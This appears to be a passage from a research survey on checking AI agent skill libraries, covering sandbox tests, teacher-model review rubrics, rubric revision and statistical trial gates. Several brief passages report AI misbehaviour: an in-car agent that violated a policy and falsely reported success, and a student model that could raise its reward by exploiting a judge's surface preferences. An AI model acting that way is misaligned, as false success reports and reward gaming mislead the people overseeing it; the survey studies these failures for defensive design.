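Even the read-first skill above has a fault that the checks miss. If the agent answers before it has searched, there is no doc_0 to open. The sandbox accepts the skill anyway, because it never carries out the READ. Conditions in HASP's own training runs also differed from the mock calls. Each search returned a short text from the teacher, and READ was switched off, so a skill that forces a READ would pass all four checks and then require an action that the agent could not take.

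A trigger that fires on every step also passes the check. If should_activate always returned true, the read-first skill would replace searches as well as answers, but all nine calls would still run without an error. The limit of two replacements per run reduces the damage, but HASP's training runs allowed only five steps, so wasting two is a large loss. Triggers seem to be hard to write well. When the teacher reviewed HASP's accepted skills, it gave them their lowest scores for the trigger and their highest for whether the code would run.

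An intervention can be valid code and still be bad advice. Suppose a skill shortens long queries by keeping only the first five words. It would turn "Walton family member died after John Walton 2005" into "Walton family member died after", which leaves out the person and the year. The result is still an Intervention with a SEARCH and a query, so the skill passes.

Other code fails only in states that the sandbox doesn't include. For example, a skill that checks dates might convert every word that starts with a digit into a number, which would work on "2005" but crash on "1990s". Adding more mock states would catch more of these errors, but someone has to think of the states first. Recorded runs are a more natural source of states. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* describes Agent Skill Induction, another system for web agents, which accepts a program only after verifying it against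 test runs.

The sandbox also tests each candidate alone, so it can't reveal conflicts between skills, such as two that replace the same proposed answer with different actions. A designer could catch direct conflicts by repeating the nine calls with the whole library loaded and looking for skills that change the same action in different ways, but this would only cover those three states.

Some systems test code more strictly before admitting it. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a system that builds skills from scientific resources and tests them on controlled inputs under fixed mock conditions. It checks that a skill handles every claimed input and file type, and that the same input always produces the same output. HASP makes each of its nine calls only once, so a function with a random element could pass and later behave differently. SKILLFOUNDRY also has a separate test for skills that need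 special infrastructure, such as job-scheduling software on a computing cluster. The paper still describes its tests as a minimum standard, because they don't attempt the full task the skill is meant for.

### Testing revisions against recorded runs

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to check changes to a skill library. It stores each skill as a contract, which consists mainly of written advice for the agent and an executable rubric, a list of criteria that a program can check in the record of a run. For example, in one skill for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the advice is to keep count of the objects the agent still has to collect. The rubric is used to check the record for signs that the agent collected enough of them.

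Skill-V never runs code written by a model. The model can only fill in criteria using a fixed set of operations, such as searching for a phrase or counting events. These operations apply to the task, the agent's actions and its observations, but not to its reasoning, so an agent can't satisfy a criterion by planning an action it never takes. This restriction makes Skill-V safer than HASP but also less capable, since its rubric can be used to evaluate a run but not to change the agent's next action.

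Each criterion has a weight. Skill-V combines the criteria of all the skills that apply to a task into one score:

q = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

The run passes if q is at least 0.7 and the run breaks no hard criterion, one that the agent must always meet. Skill-V then compares this verdict with the actual result. The rubric may be too lenient if a run passes but the task failed, or too strict if a run fails but the task succeeded. In one run that passed although the task failed, the agent had collected one object when the task required two, and Skill-V changed the rubric to count distinct objects.

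A language model proposes the revision, and a program decides whether to accept it. The program first checks the contract's format, version numbers and permitted operations, and confirms that the skill's protected statement of purpose is unchanged. It then applies the old and new rubrics to the same recorded runs and compares three measures:

- the share of runs on which the rubric and the result disagree
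- the share of successful runs that the rubric rejects
- balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects

Skill-V rejects a revision if any of the three measures gets worse. If the revision changes a hard criterion, at least one measure must also improve. The same proposal and runs always give the same decision.

A revised rubric can pass and still be poor. One skill tells the agent not to recheck places it has already inspected, and its rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. After a successful run contained such a pair, Skill-V raised the limit to three. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.67, but the new rubric still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs. The recorded runs also include the cases that prompted the revision, which gives an advantage to a change that fits only those cases.

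Skill-V does not run the agent again during this check. It uses recorded runs, which can show whether a rubric judges past behaviour better, but not whether new advice would improve behaviour.

Ma and colleagues also trained a version of the system that skipped the comparison on recorded runs. It committed 46 revisions, of which only 27 would have met every condition for acceptance and 9 made at least one measure worse. The full system committed 10, all of which met the conditions. Success on ALFWorld was 75.0% without the comparison and 95.3% with it. Both scores are consistent with a test of 64 tasks, the size of a validation batch. The gap would then be 13 tasks, which is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. However, the agent was learning while the library changed, so differences between the two training runs may explain part of the gap.

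This check applies to contracts, and most skills added to Skill-V's library had no contract when they entered. When a task fails, a model can write a new skill as text, and the agent can use it immediately, before it has a rubric. Such additions accounted for all of the library's growth from 55 to 205 entries in the ALFWorld run, while only ten revisions passed the check. When Ma and colleagues added skills without ever revising them, the success rate was 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed. The difference is three tasks out of 64, too few to show that the unchecked skills did harm.

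### Why text has no equivalent check

A skill written as plain text, such as "Read at least one source before you answer", has no code to run and can't raise an error. Its effect depends on how a model interprets it, which may differ between models and tasks. A program can still check the file's format, much as HASP checks that code parses. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) presents a library of SKILL.md packages for research and gives the rules for their headers. A header may contain only six top-level fields, including the name, description and licence, and any other is an error. HASP's own SKILL.md files would fail this check because they contain fields such as priority, although they work in HASP. A file can also pass the check and contain wrong advice.

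Besides checking the format of a written skill, most systems have a model read it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) finds that the field generally uses unit tests for code skills and model judges for written procedures. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), for example, a model decides whether a generated skill is "executable" by reading it alongside a list of available tools and looking for missing steps, unsupported tool calls and unclear end conditions. The model can then accept, correct or reject the skill without running it.

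*SkillSpec* (2026), a method for finding defects in skills, checks code and written instructions differently. For a suspected fault in code, it writes a small test and runs the original code to try to reproduce the fault. For a suspected fault in written instructions, an agent judges whether a realistic user could run into it and whether the skill would load those instructions. Unlike a test that reproduces the fault, this judgment can only show that the fault is plausible.

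Translating the text into formal rules is a partial exception. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* describes SemiA, a system that converts a skill's instructions and code into Datalog, a logic language, and checks them against safety conditions on the order of events. This could catch a procedure that deletes a file before backing it up. But the check is reliable only if the translation is accurate, and a procedure that meets every safety condition may still be useless.

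Putting text inside a program function doesn't solve the problem either. In HASP, 10 of the 26 search skills only add a fixed sentence to the agent's context when they fire. The four checks can confirm that the code adds the sentence, but they can't assess whether the sentence helps. Adding skills of this kind to the rest of HASP's library changed scores on search questions by between −3.5 and +3.5 points, depending on the question set.

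## Review by a teacher model

Code that runs without an error can still do the wrong thing, so some systems have a second model, the teacher, read each proposed skill before it enters the library. The teacher is usually stronger than the student. Teachers also write skills, choose among them and supply training examples, but these jobs don't keep bad skills out of the library.

### The teacher's four jobs

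In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, OpenAI's o3, writes the skills. It reads runs by an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that HASP also uses. It extracts the strategy that worked from each successful run, and for each failed run it identifies where the agent went wrong, what the agent should have done and the general lesson. Each skill has a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it.

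During training, o3 also reads failed runs from every type of task on which the student succeeds less than 40% of the time, then proposes new skills and improvements to old ones. The new skills are added to the library without further review. The trained student completed 89.9% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for the same reinforcement learning method without skills. A strong model can apparently write a useful skill library without a separate check on its work, at least when all the tasks belong to six fixed types.

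Part of that gain may come from training examples, which o3 also supplied. Xia and colleagues argue that an untrained student benefits little from skills, so o3 first writes runs that show how to find and apply them, and the student trains on those runs. *AutoMaster* (2026) uses generated skills only to produce training examples. An agent writes skills to guide the teacher's demonstrations, and the student trains on the best demonstrations. The student then takes the test without any of the generated skills, so a bad skill can harm it only by making the training examples worse.

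A teacher can also choose among existing skills while the agent works. HASP's teacher ranks the program functions for each question and is told to prefer a few well-targeted ones. Average accuracy on search questions was 51.0% without a teacher and 56.2% with one. Better choices may not explain the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues say in one place that the teacher only chose among skills and in another that it also rewrote queries and judged draft answers. A poor choice affects only the current question, unlike a bad skill in the library, which can affect every later one.

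Review is the only admission gate, because only a reviewer can reject a proposed skill. In HASP, the model that reviews skills also helps describe the failures they are meant to fix, so when it judges whether a failure is real, it is partly judging its own diagnosis.

### The case for letting the student write

*SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student should manage its own library. When a teacher writes skills on a fixed schedule, the student learns to use them but never learns to notice and repair a wrong one. The paper also objects that SkillRL rewards the student only for completing tasks. Because a task can succeed despite a bad skill, that reward can't separate a useful skill from one that merely looks plausible.

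SkillMaster therefore adds a review step after every task. The student sees the task, the skills it used, the record of its run and the result. It must then do exactly one of three things: propose a new skill, update an old one or leave the library alone. During training, the system tests each change on four related tasks, running each task once with the old library and once with the changed one. A failed task scores 0. A successful task scores 1 plus the share of the step limit left unused, so a success in 25 steps out of 50 scores 1.5. The utility of the change is

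R = d + 0.3 × (w − l) / 4

where d is the average change in score, w is the number of tasks that scored higher with the changed library, and l is the number that scored lower. The change stays only if R is above zero. R also forms part of the reward that trains the student's editing decisions.

Suppose the step limit is 50 and a new skill is tested on four tasks. One task that used to fail now succeeds in 25 steps, which raises its score by 1.5. The other three still succeed but take five more steps, which lowers each of their scores by 0.1. The average change is 0.30, and 0.15 is subtracted because one score rose and three fell, so R is 0.15 and the skill stays. Keeping it is right if it caused the new success, but an agent's runs vary, and one run per task with each library isn't enough to rule out luck.

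Using the same base model, SkillMaster completed 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.9% for SkillRL. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, SkillMaster succeeded on 82.0% of tasks and SkillRL on 72.7%. Their results on search questions were nearly the same, at 48.0% for SkillMaster and 47.1% for SkillRL.

These results don't show that a student can do without a teacher. Claude wrote the examples that first taught SkillMaster's student to use skills, and o3 wrote the starting library, which came from SkillRL. SkillMaster's student also received measured feedback on its edits, which SkillRL's teacher did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who edits the skills. A fairer test would put o3's proposals through the same four-task trial.

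SkillMaster also stops using the trial once training ends. Every valid edit then takes effect immediately during evaluation, so the library depends entirely on what the student learned about editing. HASP keeps writing and reviewing separate throughout.

### HASP's rubric

HASP uses a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as its teacher. For each candidate skill, the teacher receives a header, the trigger conditions, a description of the intervention, the full text and code, and details of the group of failures that prompted the skill. Its instructions explain how program functions work and list the fields of the agent's state that a trigger can use. The teacher is not given any runs in which an agent used the skill.

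The teacher model scores a skill from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions and comments briefly on each. The example scores in the table are averages over five versions of a HASP skill meant to prevent unsupported answers.

| Dimension | What the teacher has to judge | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether the failure is real and keeps recurring, whether the skill goes beyond a single case, and whether it differs from existing skills | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
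| Trigger | Whether the condition is specific and deterministic, uses available fields, and is neither too broad nor too narrow | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Intervention | Whether it addresses the failure, could have harmful side effects, or blocks more than it should | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.184 |
| Executability | Whether the code fits the interface, would load without errors and returns the right types | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.196 |
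| Validation utility | Whether it will probably reduce the failure, carry over to new questions and work well with existing skills | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.129 |

The total is a weighted sum:

Q = 0.25 concept + 0.20 trigger + 0.20 intervention + 0.20 executability + 0.15 validation utility

For the example, Q is 0.894, or about 0.89.

If executability is below 0.30, HASP rejects the candidate whatever its total score, because a better trigger can't fix a skill that doesn't run. Otherwise, a skill for a known category of failure needs a total of at least 0.60, and one that opens a new category needs at least 0.75. The threshold is higher for new categories because each one adds to the agent's choices on every later question. HASP sends candidates that score at least 0.42 but less than 0.60 back for revision and rejects those that score lower. Liu and colleagues do not specify what happens to a skill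 in a new category that scores between 0.60 and 0.75.

An appendix to the HASP paper complicates these rules. The teacher must end its review with the word ACCEPT, REVISE or REJECT, and this verdict overrides the score but not the executability rule. The 0.60 and 0.42 thresholds apply only to reviews without a readable verdict. However, the appendix also lists 0.60 and 0.75 as separate conditions for entering the library, so it is unclear whether a skill with a score of 0.50 and the verdict ACCEPT would get in.

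The teacher also has to judge whether a skill differs from existing ones and whether it will work well with them. Both questions seem hard to answer because the materials that Liu and colleagues list do not include the existing skills. The details of the failure group may show whether the category is new, but not whether another skill already replaces the same action.

### What a high total can hide

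Executability makes up a fifth of the total score, although the executable check has already tested it. Among the skills that HASP accepted for search questions, the average executability score was 0.95, so this dimension adds nearly the same amount to every candidate. A skill with a perfect 1.0 starts with 0.20 points, so its scores on the other dimensions can average less than the threshold. They need to average only 0.50 to reach the 0.60 bar for a known category, and about 0.69 to reach the bar for a new one.

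A weighted sum also lets high scores make up for a very low one. If the teacher gave the example skill 0 for validation utility, meaning that it expected no benefit, the total would fall from 0.894 to 0.765, which would still meet the threshold for a new category. If it gave 0 for the intervention instead, the total would be 0.710, enough for a known category.

The second case matters most for safety, since harmful side effects are covered by only one of the three questions under the intervention score. HASP has no separate safety score and no minimum intervention score, so a skill that fixes the failure well but does damage elsewhere could lose a few tenths on one dimension and still pass comfortably. Such a skill should be rejected for the same reason as code that can't run, because a clear concept doesn't make it acceptable. The teacher can still write REJECT, so its verdict may be a better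 safeguard than its score. Safety can also be assessed separately, as in the benchmark SkillLearnBench, which according to *SkillEval* (2026) assesses the safety of a skill's text alongside its coverage and executability.

It is hard to tell how selective the review is in practice. In the library-growth runs for which Liu and colleagues report scores, HASP did not enforce the thresholds; it added every candidate that compiled, and stored the review scores for later use. Those runs added 85 skills for search, mathematics and coding, with a lowest score of 0.665. A threshold of 0.60 would have rejected none of them, while a threshold of 0.75 for every skill would have kept 52. The lack of rejections is hard to reconcile with the reported drop in search accuracy from 60.3% to 48.8% when teacher review was removed, since a review that rejects nothing should make no difference.

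The scores may be high because the student wrote no bad skills that compiled, or because the teacher gives anything coherent a score above 0.60. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Editing instead of scoring

In *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model, called the Curator, edits skills itself instead of only scoring them and sending them back to be improved. The agent is an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. One policy requires the fan to be at level 2 or higher before the assistant turns on the front window defrost. In one test, the researchers removed the fan control. The agent without TRACE's skills turned on the defrost anyway and reported success, while the agent with them explained why it could not comply with the request.

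After each round of tasks, the Curator groups the runs by the skills the agent used. For each skill, it compares runs that succeeded with runs that failed, and it rewrites the skill or splits it if it has grown too large. It also looks through runs that used no known skill, and writes a new skill if it finds a recurring pattern that the library doesn't cover. Before the new library takes effect, the Curator checks the boundaries between skills. It also removes task identifiers, memorised answers and values specific to one environment.

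That last step addresses a problem that may not show in the student's own results. The Curator sees the expected actions for each task, so it could write an answer into a skill, and the agent would then do better on that task without having learned anything general. The Curator's materials therefore mark which facts the agent would have had at the time. HASP's teacher also sees correct answers when it describes failures. It guards against memorised answers by assessing whether a skill goes beyond a single case, but this affects only part of one score. The Curator can delete the offending value and keep the rest of the skill. For the spreadsheet rule in *SKILL-KD* that repaired cells P6:Q6, it would replace the cell addresses with a description of what the cells contain.

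The Curator also has better evidence than HASP's teacher, because it reads runs in which the agent used the skill. But it is less independent, since the same model edits the skills and then checks the edited library. If it misdiagnoses why a run failed, it may miss the resulting mistake in its edit.

Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent completed a task in all three of three attempts. With GPT-5.5, this rate rose from 59.9% to 94.5% on the public tasks, but the Curator had used those tasks to develop the skills. In a fairer test, with 30 hidden tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 50% to 70%, or six more tasks. That suggests the skills carry over to new tasks, although 30 tasks leave a lot of room for chance. The agent also used 72% more tokens per attempt. No comparison isolates the effect of removing memorised answers, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

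### Predicting usefulness from the text

Having a teacher model read a skill is much cheaper than trying the skill out, which would need many runs of the agent for each candidate. In HASP's three library-growth runs, the teacher processed about 25 million tokens and wrote about 5 million. At the list prices that Liu and colleagues give, this cost about $113, or $1.30 for each of the 85 skills, including both the reviews and the analysis of failures.

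Reviewing skills by reading them is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tell which skills will help. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better skill in each of 151 pairs, having already measured how each skill affected task results. It was right 46.4% of the time, which is about chance. It was right only 15.8% of the time when the two skills differed by at least five points, though these pairs should have been easier to judge.

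The second figure is stranger than the first, because a judge choosing at random would be right about half the time. The percentage would fit 3 correct answers out of 19, and random choices would rarely do that badly, even with so few pairs. The judge may have preferred some visible quality, such as thoroughness, that made these skills worse in use. If so, a stricter review by the same judge would make the library worse, because it would reject more of the skills that help.

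This is strong evidence against using a model's opinion to rank skills, but the teacher in HASP sees one candidate at a time and decides whether it is good enough. A judge that can't choose between two sensible skills might still recognise one that addresses the wrong failure or whose trigger fires on every step. The teacher can also answer some of its questions by reading the code carefully, such as whether a trigger uses available fields. Other questions require a forecast, such as whether a skill will carry over to unseen questions. Huang and colleagues' result casts doubt mainly on the forecasts. The dimension devoted to them has the lowest weight in HASP's formula, though judging whether a trigger is too broad or an intervention harmful also requires some prediction.

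### A strong teacher and a weaker student

A teacher that judges skills well for itself may judge them badly for another model. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same skills suit models of different sizes. They wrote a shorter and a more detailed version of SkillRL's library for ALFWorld, keeping its principles, and gave each of the three versions to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

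No version was best for every model. The smallest model did best with the original skills, and the two largest did best with the detailed ones. The 8B model did best with no skills. In the main comparison, it completed 32.1% of tasks without skills and 25.0% with the original library. Yu and colleagues read its runs and found that it often took a short, direct route to the goal without skills, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate unnecessarily.

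| Model | No skills | Original library | Skills adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The scores fit a test of 140 tasks, so the 8B model solved ten fewer tasks with the original library. Chance could explain that gap and the other three models' smaller gains, so the scores are weak evidence at best that the library harmed the 8B model. The runs that Yu and colleagues inspected strengthen the case, as does a parallel experiment in which Gemma3 models also differed in which skills suited them.

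The last column shows the results of MASA, the researchers' method for adapting a skill library to a model. A stronger teacher reads the target model's failed runs and a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, then rewrites the skills. MASA judges the rewrites by the target model's results, not by the teacher's approval. For general skills, the system runs the target model on the full set of tasks and keeps a rewrite only if it earns a higher reward than the current best. The reward is task success minus a penalty for steps that change nothing, such as repeated invalid actions. For skills specific to one type of task, the system tries several branches of rewrites and gives more runs to the promising ones. The whole process takes hundreds to thousands of runs.

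HASP's review materials don't include a profile of the student or results from the student's use of the skill. A note that is clear to GPT-4o might confuse the student or lead it to run needless searches. This problem should be smaller for skills that replace an action, because their code takes effect regardless of how the student would interpret it. On search questions, about a third of HASP's interventions only added a note.

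TRACE provides some contrary evidence. Wu and colleagues developed its skills entirely on runs by GPT-5.5, then gave them unchanged to GLM-5.2, a model from another company. The share of tasks that GLM-5.2 completed in all three attempts rose from 62.8% to 84.8%. This 22-point gain is large, though smaller than GPT-5.5's gain of 34.6 points. However, the Curator had already worked on these tasks. Both models are also far more capable than those that Yu and colleagues tested. Skills probably transfer more easily between two strong models than from a strong model to a weak one, so a strong teacher's judgement may be a safer guide when the student is strong too.

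A skill has to suit the student model and contain information the student lacks, so letting the student write it is not enough. When Guo and colleagues had models rewrite expert skills in their own words, the models performed worse with the rewritten versions.

### Inconsistent judges

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) presents a review procedure for SKILL.md files in which a model marks each criterion pass or fail and scores it from 0 to 10. The criteria include whether an agent could follow the instructions without further context and whether the examples cover realistic requests. The model catches faults that a format check misses, such as a skill that mentions error handling but doesn't explain how to handle any particular error. A fixed threshold on these scores works only if the model would give the same skill about the same score again.

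The researchers then had three different models judge the same 145 skills and concluded that absolute scores depend on the judge. A threshold of 0.60 is therefore specific to one teacher. A designer who replaces GPT-4o with a newer model but keeps the same thresholds may unintentionally make the gate stricter or more lenient. HASP avoided this by using one fixed version of GPT-4o throughout its experiments.

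Small differences in scoring can also change a decision. The lowest-scoring skill in HASP's search library had a total score of 0.745. If it had opened a new category, it would have missed the threshold by 0.005. Raising any one of its five scores by 0.1 would have been enough for it to pass, and a second review could easily differ by that much.

*SkillEval* summarises earlier research on what influences model judges. Strong judges often agree with people about the quality of conversation and other text, but their reliability varies with the model, the task and the property being assessed. Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the order of two candidates can change which one a judge prefers. HASP avoids this order effect because its teacher sees one skill at a time. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant information can affect a judge's decision. This is a greater concern here because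 a skill comes with a header, a description and examples as well as its code.

The most relevant finding for code skills is that judges can change their scores after surface edits, such as changes to names or comments, that leave a program's behaviour unchanged (Moon et al., 2026). The comments in the faulty spreadsheet script from *SKILLFLOW* listed several kinds of formula that the code did not handle, so a judge swayed by comments might have approved it.

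Surface features matter even more if the student can learn to exploit them. HASP's full version can use the review score to train the student to write skills, with this reward:

reward = Q + 0.5 × (change in validation accuracy)

If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as Q does, a skill that raises accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the reward. The student can get the same increase by raising the concept score from 0.70 to 0.90, perhaps just by writing a better description. A single skill rarely changes accuracy that much, so most of the reward comes from the teacher's opinion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a library may get worse over time if its skills reflect the teacher's biases.

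A designer can test a teacher model before relying on it. Reviewing the same skills twice shows how much the scores vary, and reviewing them again after changing only names and comments shows whether superficial changes affect the scores. The most informative test is to include skills that are known to be bad, such as one with a trigger that always fires or one that deletes the important words from a query. HASP's scores for its 85 skills don't include any known-bad ones, so they can't show whether its teacher would have caught a bad skill.

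## Testing a new skill on tasks before admitting it

In a task trial, the agent attempts the same tasks with and without a proposed skill, and the skill enters the library if the results improve. This measures the skill's benefit, which HASP's teacher only predicts when it scores "validation utility". But an agent can succeed or fail on the same task by luck, so a small trial can easily give a misleading result.

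### The average paired difference

Most trials use some version of the average paired difference:

U(s) = (1/n) × Σ [Y(x, with s) − Y(x, without s)]

Here, s is the proposed skill and n is the number of tasks. Y is 1 if the agent completes task x and 0 if it doesn't. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent succeeds only with the skill (a win), subtracts 1 if it succeeds only without it (a loss), and adds nothing if the results match.

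Suppose a designer tries the read-first skill on four questions. The agent answers two correctly only with the skill, one only without it, and one both with and without it. U is then (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.25.

Running the agent with and without skill s on the same tasks prevents an easy set of tasks from making the skill look good, but the results still vary by chance from run to run. The designer also has to decide whether "without s" means an empty library or the current one, and this choice matters a lot.

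### A trial on four tasks

*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes Student-Aware Teaching (SAT), in which a teacher model writes skills for one specific student model. The harness is the software around the student that supplies its tools and limits its actions. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash to do tasks such as renaming files and restocking an inventory. The teacher studied the student's failures, tested its limits with increasingly large tasks, and proposed up to three short text skills per round.

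SAT tests each candidate skill on up to four tasks from the category it was written for. The student attempts each task once with only the candidate and once with an empty library, both at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. SAT admits the skill if U is above zero and rejects it if there is no matching task. The student also attempts up to two tasks from other categories to check for interference, but SAT only logs that result, so it would still admit a skill that fixes inventory tasks and breaks arithmetic ones.

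Over four runs, the student completed 86.5% of the test tasks with SAT's skills and 75.0% with none. It completed 81.0% with skills from a teacher that saw failed runs but did not build a model of the student. Both teachers' skills went through the same trial, so the gap between them doesn't measure the trial's effect, and the experiment included no version without the trial.

There is some evidence that the trial protected the library. Liu and Wu gave the teacher a deliberately false description of the student, as either far stronger or far weaker than it was. The misled teacher wrote 48 candidate skills, and none passed the trial. The student then scored about the same as it did without teaching. But nobody tried the rejected skills on a larger set of tasks, so we don't know how many were bad.

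Most of SAT's trials used fewer than four tasks. Of the 12 SAT skills with complete records from the main experiment, eight were admitted based on a single task each. Half of the 12 were for renaming files, and each run had only one renaming task to test them on.

A positive trial only sometimes predicted better results later. In a longer, eight-round run, a skill for finding files in nested folders passed its single trial task, and success on renaming tasks rose from 30% to 100%. In the same run, each teacher got two inventory skills admitted, with U between 0.25 and 0.50, but none of the four seems to have helped. The student finished at 55.0% on inventory tasks with SAT's library and 56.7% with the other teacher's, compared with 56.7% without any skills.

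### How often chance admits a skill

A small trial can admit a useless skill by luck. Suppose, as a simplification, that each run has an independent 50% chance of success, with or without the skill. If the agent runs four tasks each way, the two sides tie 27% of the time. The skill appears to help in half of the remaining cases, so a trial that admits any skill with more successes would admit this one about 36% of the time.

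The table gives the chance of admission for three kinds of skill under the same assumptions.

| Tasks | Gain required | Skill cuts success to 40% | Skill has no effect | Skill raises success to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | Any | 26% | 36% | 48% |
| 20 | Any | 21% | 44% | 68% |
| 100 | Any | 7% | 47% | 91% |
| 100 | 10 points or more | Under 1% | 9% | 53% |

A four-task trial admits a harmful skill about a quarter of the time and rejects a good one about half the time. A 100-task trial rarely admits the harmful skill. But larger trials admit more skills that have no effect, because ties become rarer and such a skill is as likely to look slightly helpful as slightly harmful. The rate at which these skills are admitted approaches 50% as the number of tasks grows.

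The test keeps useless skills out only if it requires a minimum improvement. The ten-point minimum in the last row also rejects nearly half of the skills that really do add ten points. That may be acceptable in a large library, where every useless skill makes the right one harder to find.

Real trials can be less noisy than this model. In Liu and Wu's main experiment, the student without skills failed every renaming task in the final tests and passed every bug-repair task. When an agent always fails without help, a single success with a new skill is strong evidence that the skill works, so a one-task renaming trial is more reliable than the table suggests. Inventory tasks, which the student completed 74% of the time without skills, are closer to the model. The 48 rejections also suggest low noise, unless most of those skills did real harm. If each skill had a 25% chance of being admitted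 by luck, all 48 would be rejected only about once in a million times.

### Testing a skill alone or in the library

SAT compares the agent's performance with only the candidate skill to its performance with an empty library, so it can admit skills that add nothing to those already in the library. In one run, three renaming skills each turned the same failed task into a success. The first one admitted was enough to fix the task, so the other two probably added little. SAT limits this redundancy by keeping at most two active skills in each category.

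Skills that help on their own can also conflict with each other. One SAT library has a skill for skipping intermediate checks when working through a chain of files, and another for checking every stage of a pipeline. SAT normally gives the student only skills from the current task's category, so the student doesn't normally get both.

Liu and Wu also tested giving the student the whole library. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller student with its own library, completed 43.3% of tasks without skills, 51.7% when it chose its own skills, and 29.2% with every active skill in its context. The loss of 14.1 points compared with using no skills has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 27.5 points, so some harm is likely but its size is uncertain. SAT's libraries start with six generic skills that never go through a trial, which may have contributed to the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, gained between 7 and 13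 points from receiving everything in its libraries.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by running the trial on the current library with and without the candidate skill, as SkillMaster does during training. The difference in results shows what the candidate adds to the existing skills, but only for that version of the library.

Testing for interference takes more tasks than SAT uses. In the simplified model, with two tasks from other categories, a harmless skill would appear harmful 31% of the time. A skill that cut success on those tasks from 50% to 40% would appear harmful only 39% of the time. If SAT rejected skills based on those two tasks, it would reject harmless skills almost as often as harmful ones. A better test would use many tasks that the agent already completes, since a skill can only cause new failures on those.

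### Lucky winners on a reused test set

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) uses trials to improve a single skill document. A separate model reads scored runs and proposes limited additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises the score on validation tasks, which are separate from those that prompted the edit. Across 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software, it matched or beat every method it was compared with, including human-written skills. However, it sets no minimum gain, so one extra success on the validation tasks is enough for it to keep an edit.

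Reusing the same validation tasks for many edits makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose a system tries 20 useless edits on the same 100 tasks, with the ten-point margin from the table. Each has a 9% chance of passing. If their results are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one passes. The system will then build on that edit, and the edit's score on those tasks will overstate how good it is.

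Reusing stored results from runs without the new skill saves money but adds another bias. If the agent failed a task by bad luck in the stored run, every later candidate skill is likely to get credit for an improvement on that task, even if it doesn't help.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep SkillOpt's way of proposing edits but replace its rule for accepting them. SAGE counts the wins, w, and the losses, l, and applies three conditions:

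- w − λl must be above zero, where λ is at least 1 and sets how much worse a loss is than a win is good.
- The wins must be too numerous, relative to the losses, for chance to be a likely explanation.
- The edit must not break more than a set share of the tasks that the current skill already completes.

Let λ = 1 in the second condition. If wins and losses were equally likely, a record of five wins and three losses or better would occur 36% of the time, and eight wins with no losses would occur 0.4% of the time. Four wins out of four would occur 6% of the time, so no skill could pass a four-task trial at the conventional 5% level.

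With DeepSeek-V4 as the agent, SkillOpt accepted edits that broke 36.5% of the tasks the agent had been completing on a mathematics benchmark and 42.8% on OfficeQA, a set of business questions. The edits SAGE accepted broke none on either benchmark. A gate that accepts nothing would also break none, so the final scores are better evidence. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing wins and losses contributed 6.2 of those points, and the statistical test contributed the other 2.5.

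Wang, Xia and colleagues don't report the starting skill's score with these results. Some of the gain may come from rejecting edits that would have damaged an already good skill, rather than from finding edits that improved it. They also acknowledge that SAGE's test covers one comparison at a time, so it doesn't control the errors that build up when many edits are judged on the same tasks.

The gate in *SkillSpec* commits only changes that succeed in repeated runs, which reduces the effect of chance in the agent's runs but not in the selection of test tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares SkillOpt with SkillBoost, which also limits losses on individual cases and groups of cases, and with SkillX, which saves any changed document that isn't empty. To address the reuse of test tasks directly, a designer can reserve some that no earlier candidate has faced.

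### Expanding a skill's scope step by step

A skill that fixes the task it came from may still fail on similar ones. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) therefore requires new evidence each time a skill's scope grows. When the agent fails a task, a teacher that knows the correct answer writes a short patch, and the agent tries again with the patch in its context. The teacher gets up to three attempts, and SkillCommit rejects any patch that contains the answer.

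This first test is weak because it starts from a run that failed. Suppose the agent completes a task half of the time and fails it once. If the teacher then writes three useless patches, the agent still has an 87.5% chance of succeeding with at least one of them. In practice, 88.0% of failures led to a patch that passed. Without rerunning the agent with no patch, we can't tell how many of those patches passed by luck. On questions about the NBA's rules for trades and signings, a library of validated patches alone raised the number of correct answers only from 13 to 15 out of 45.

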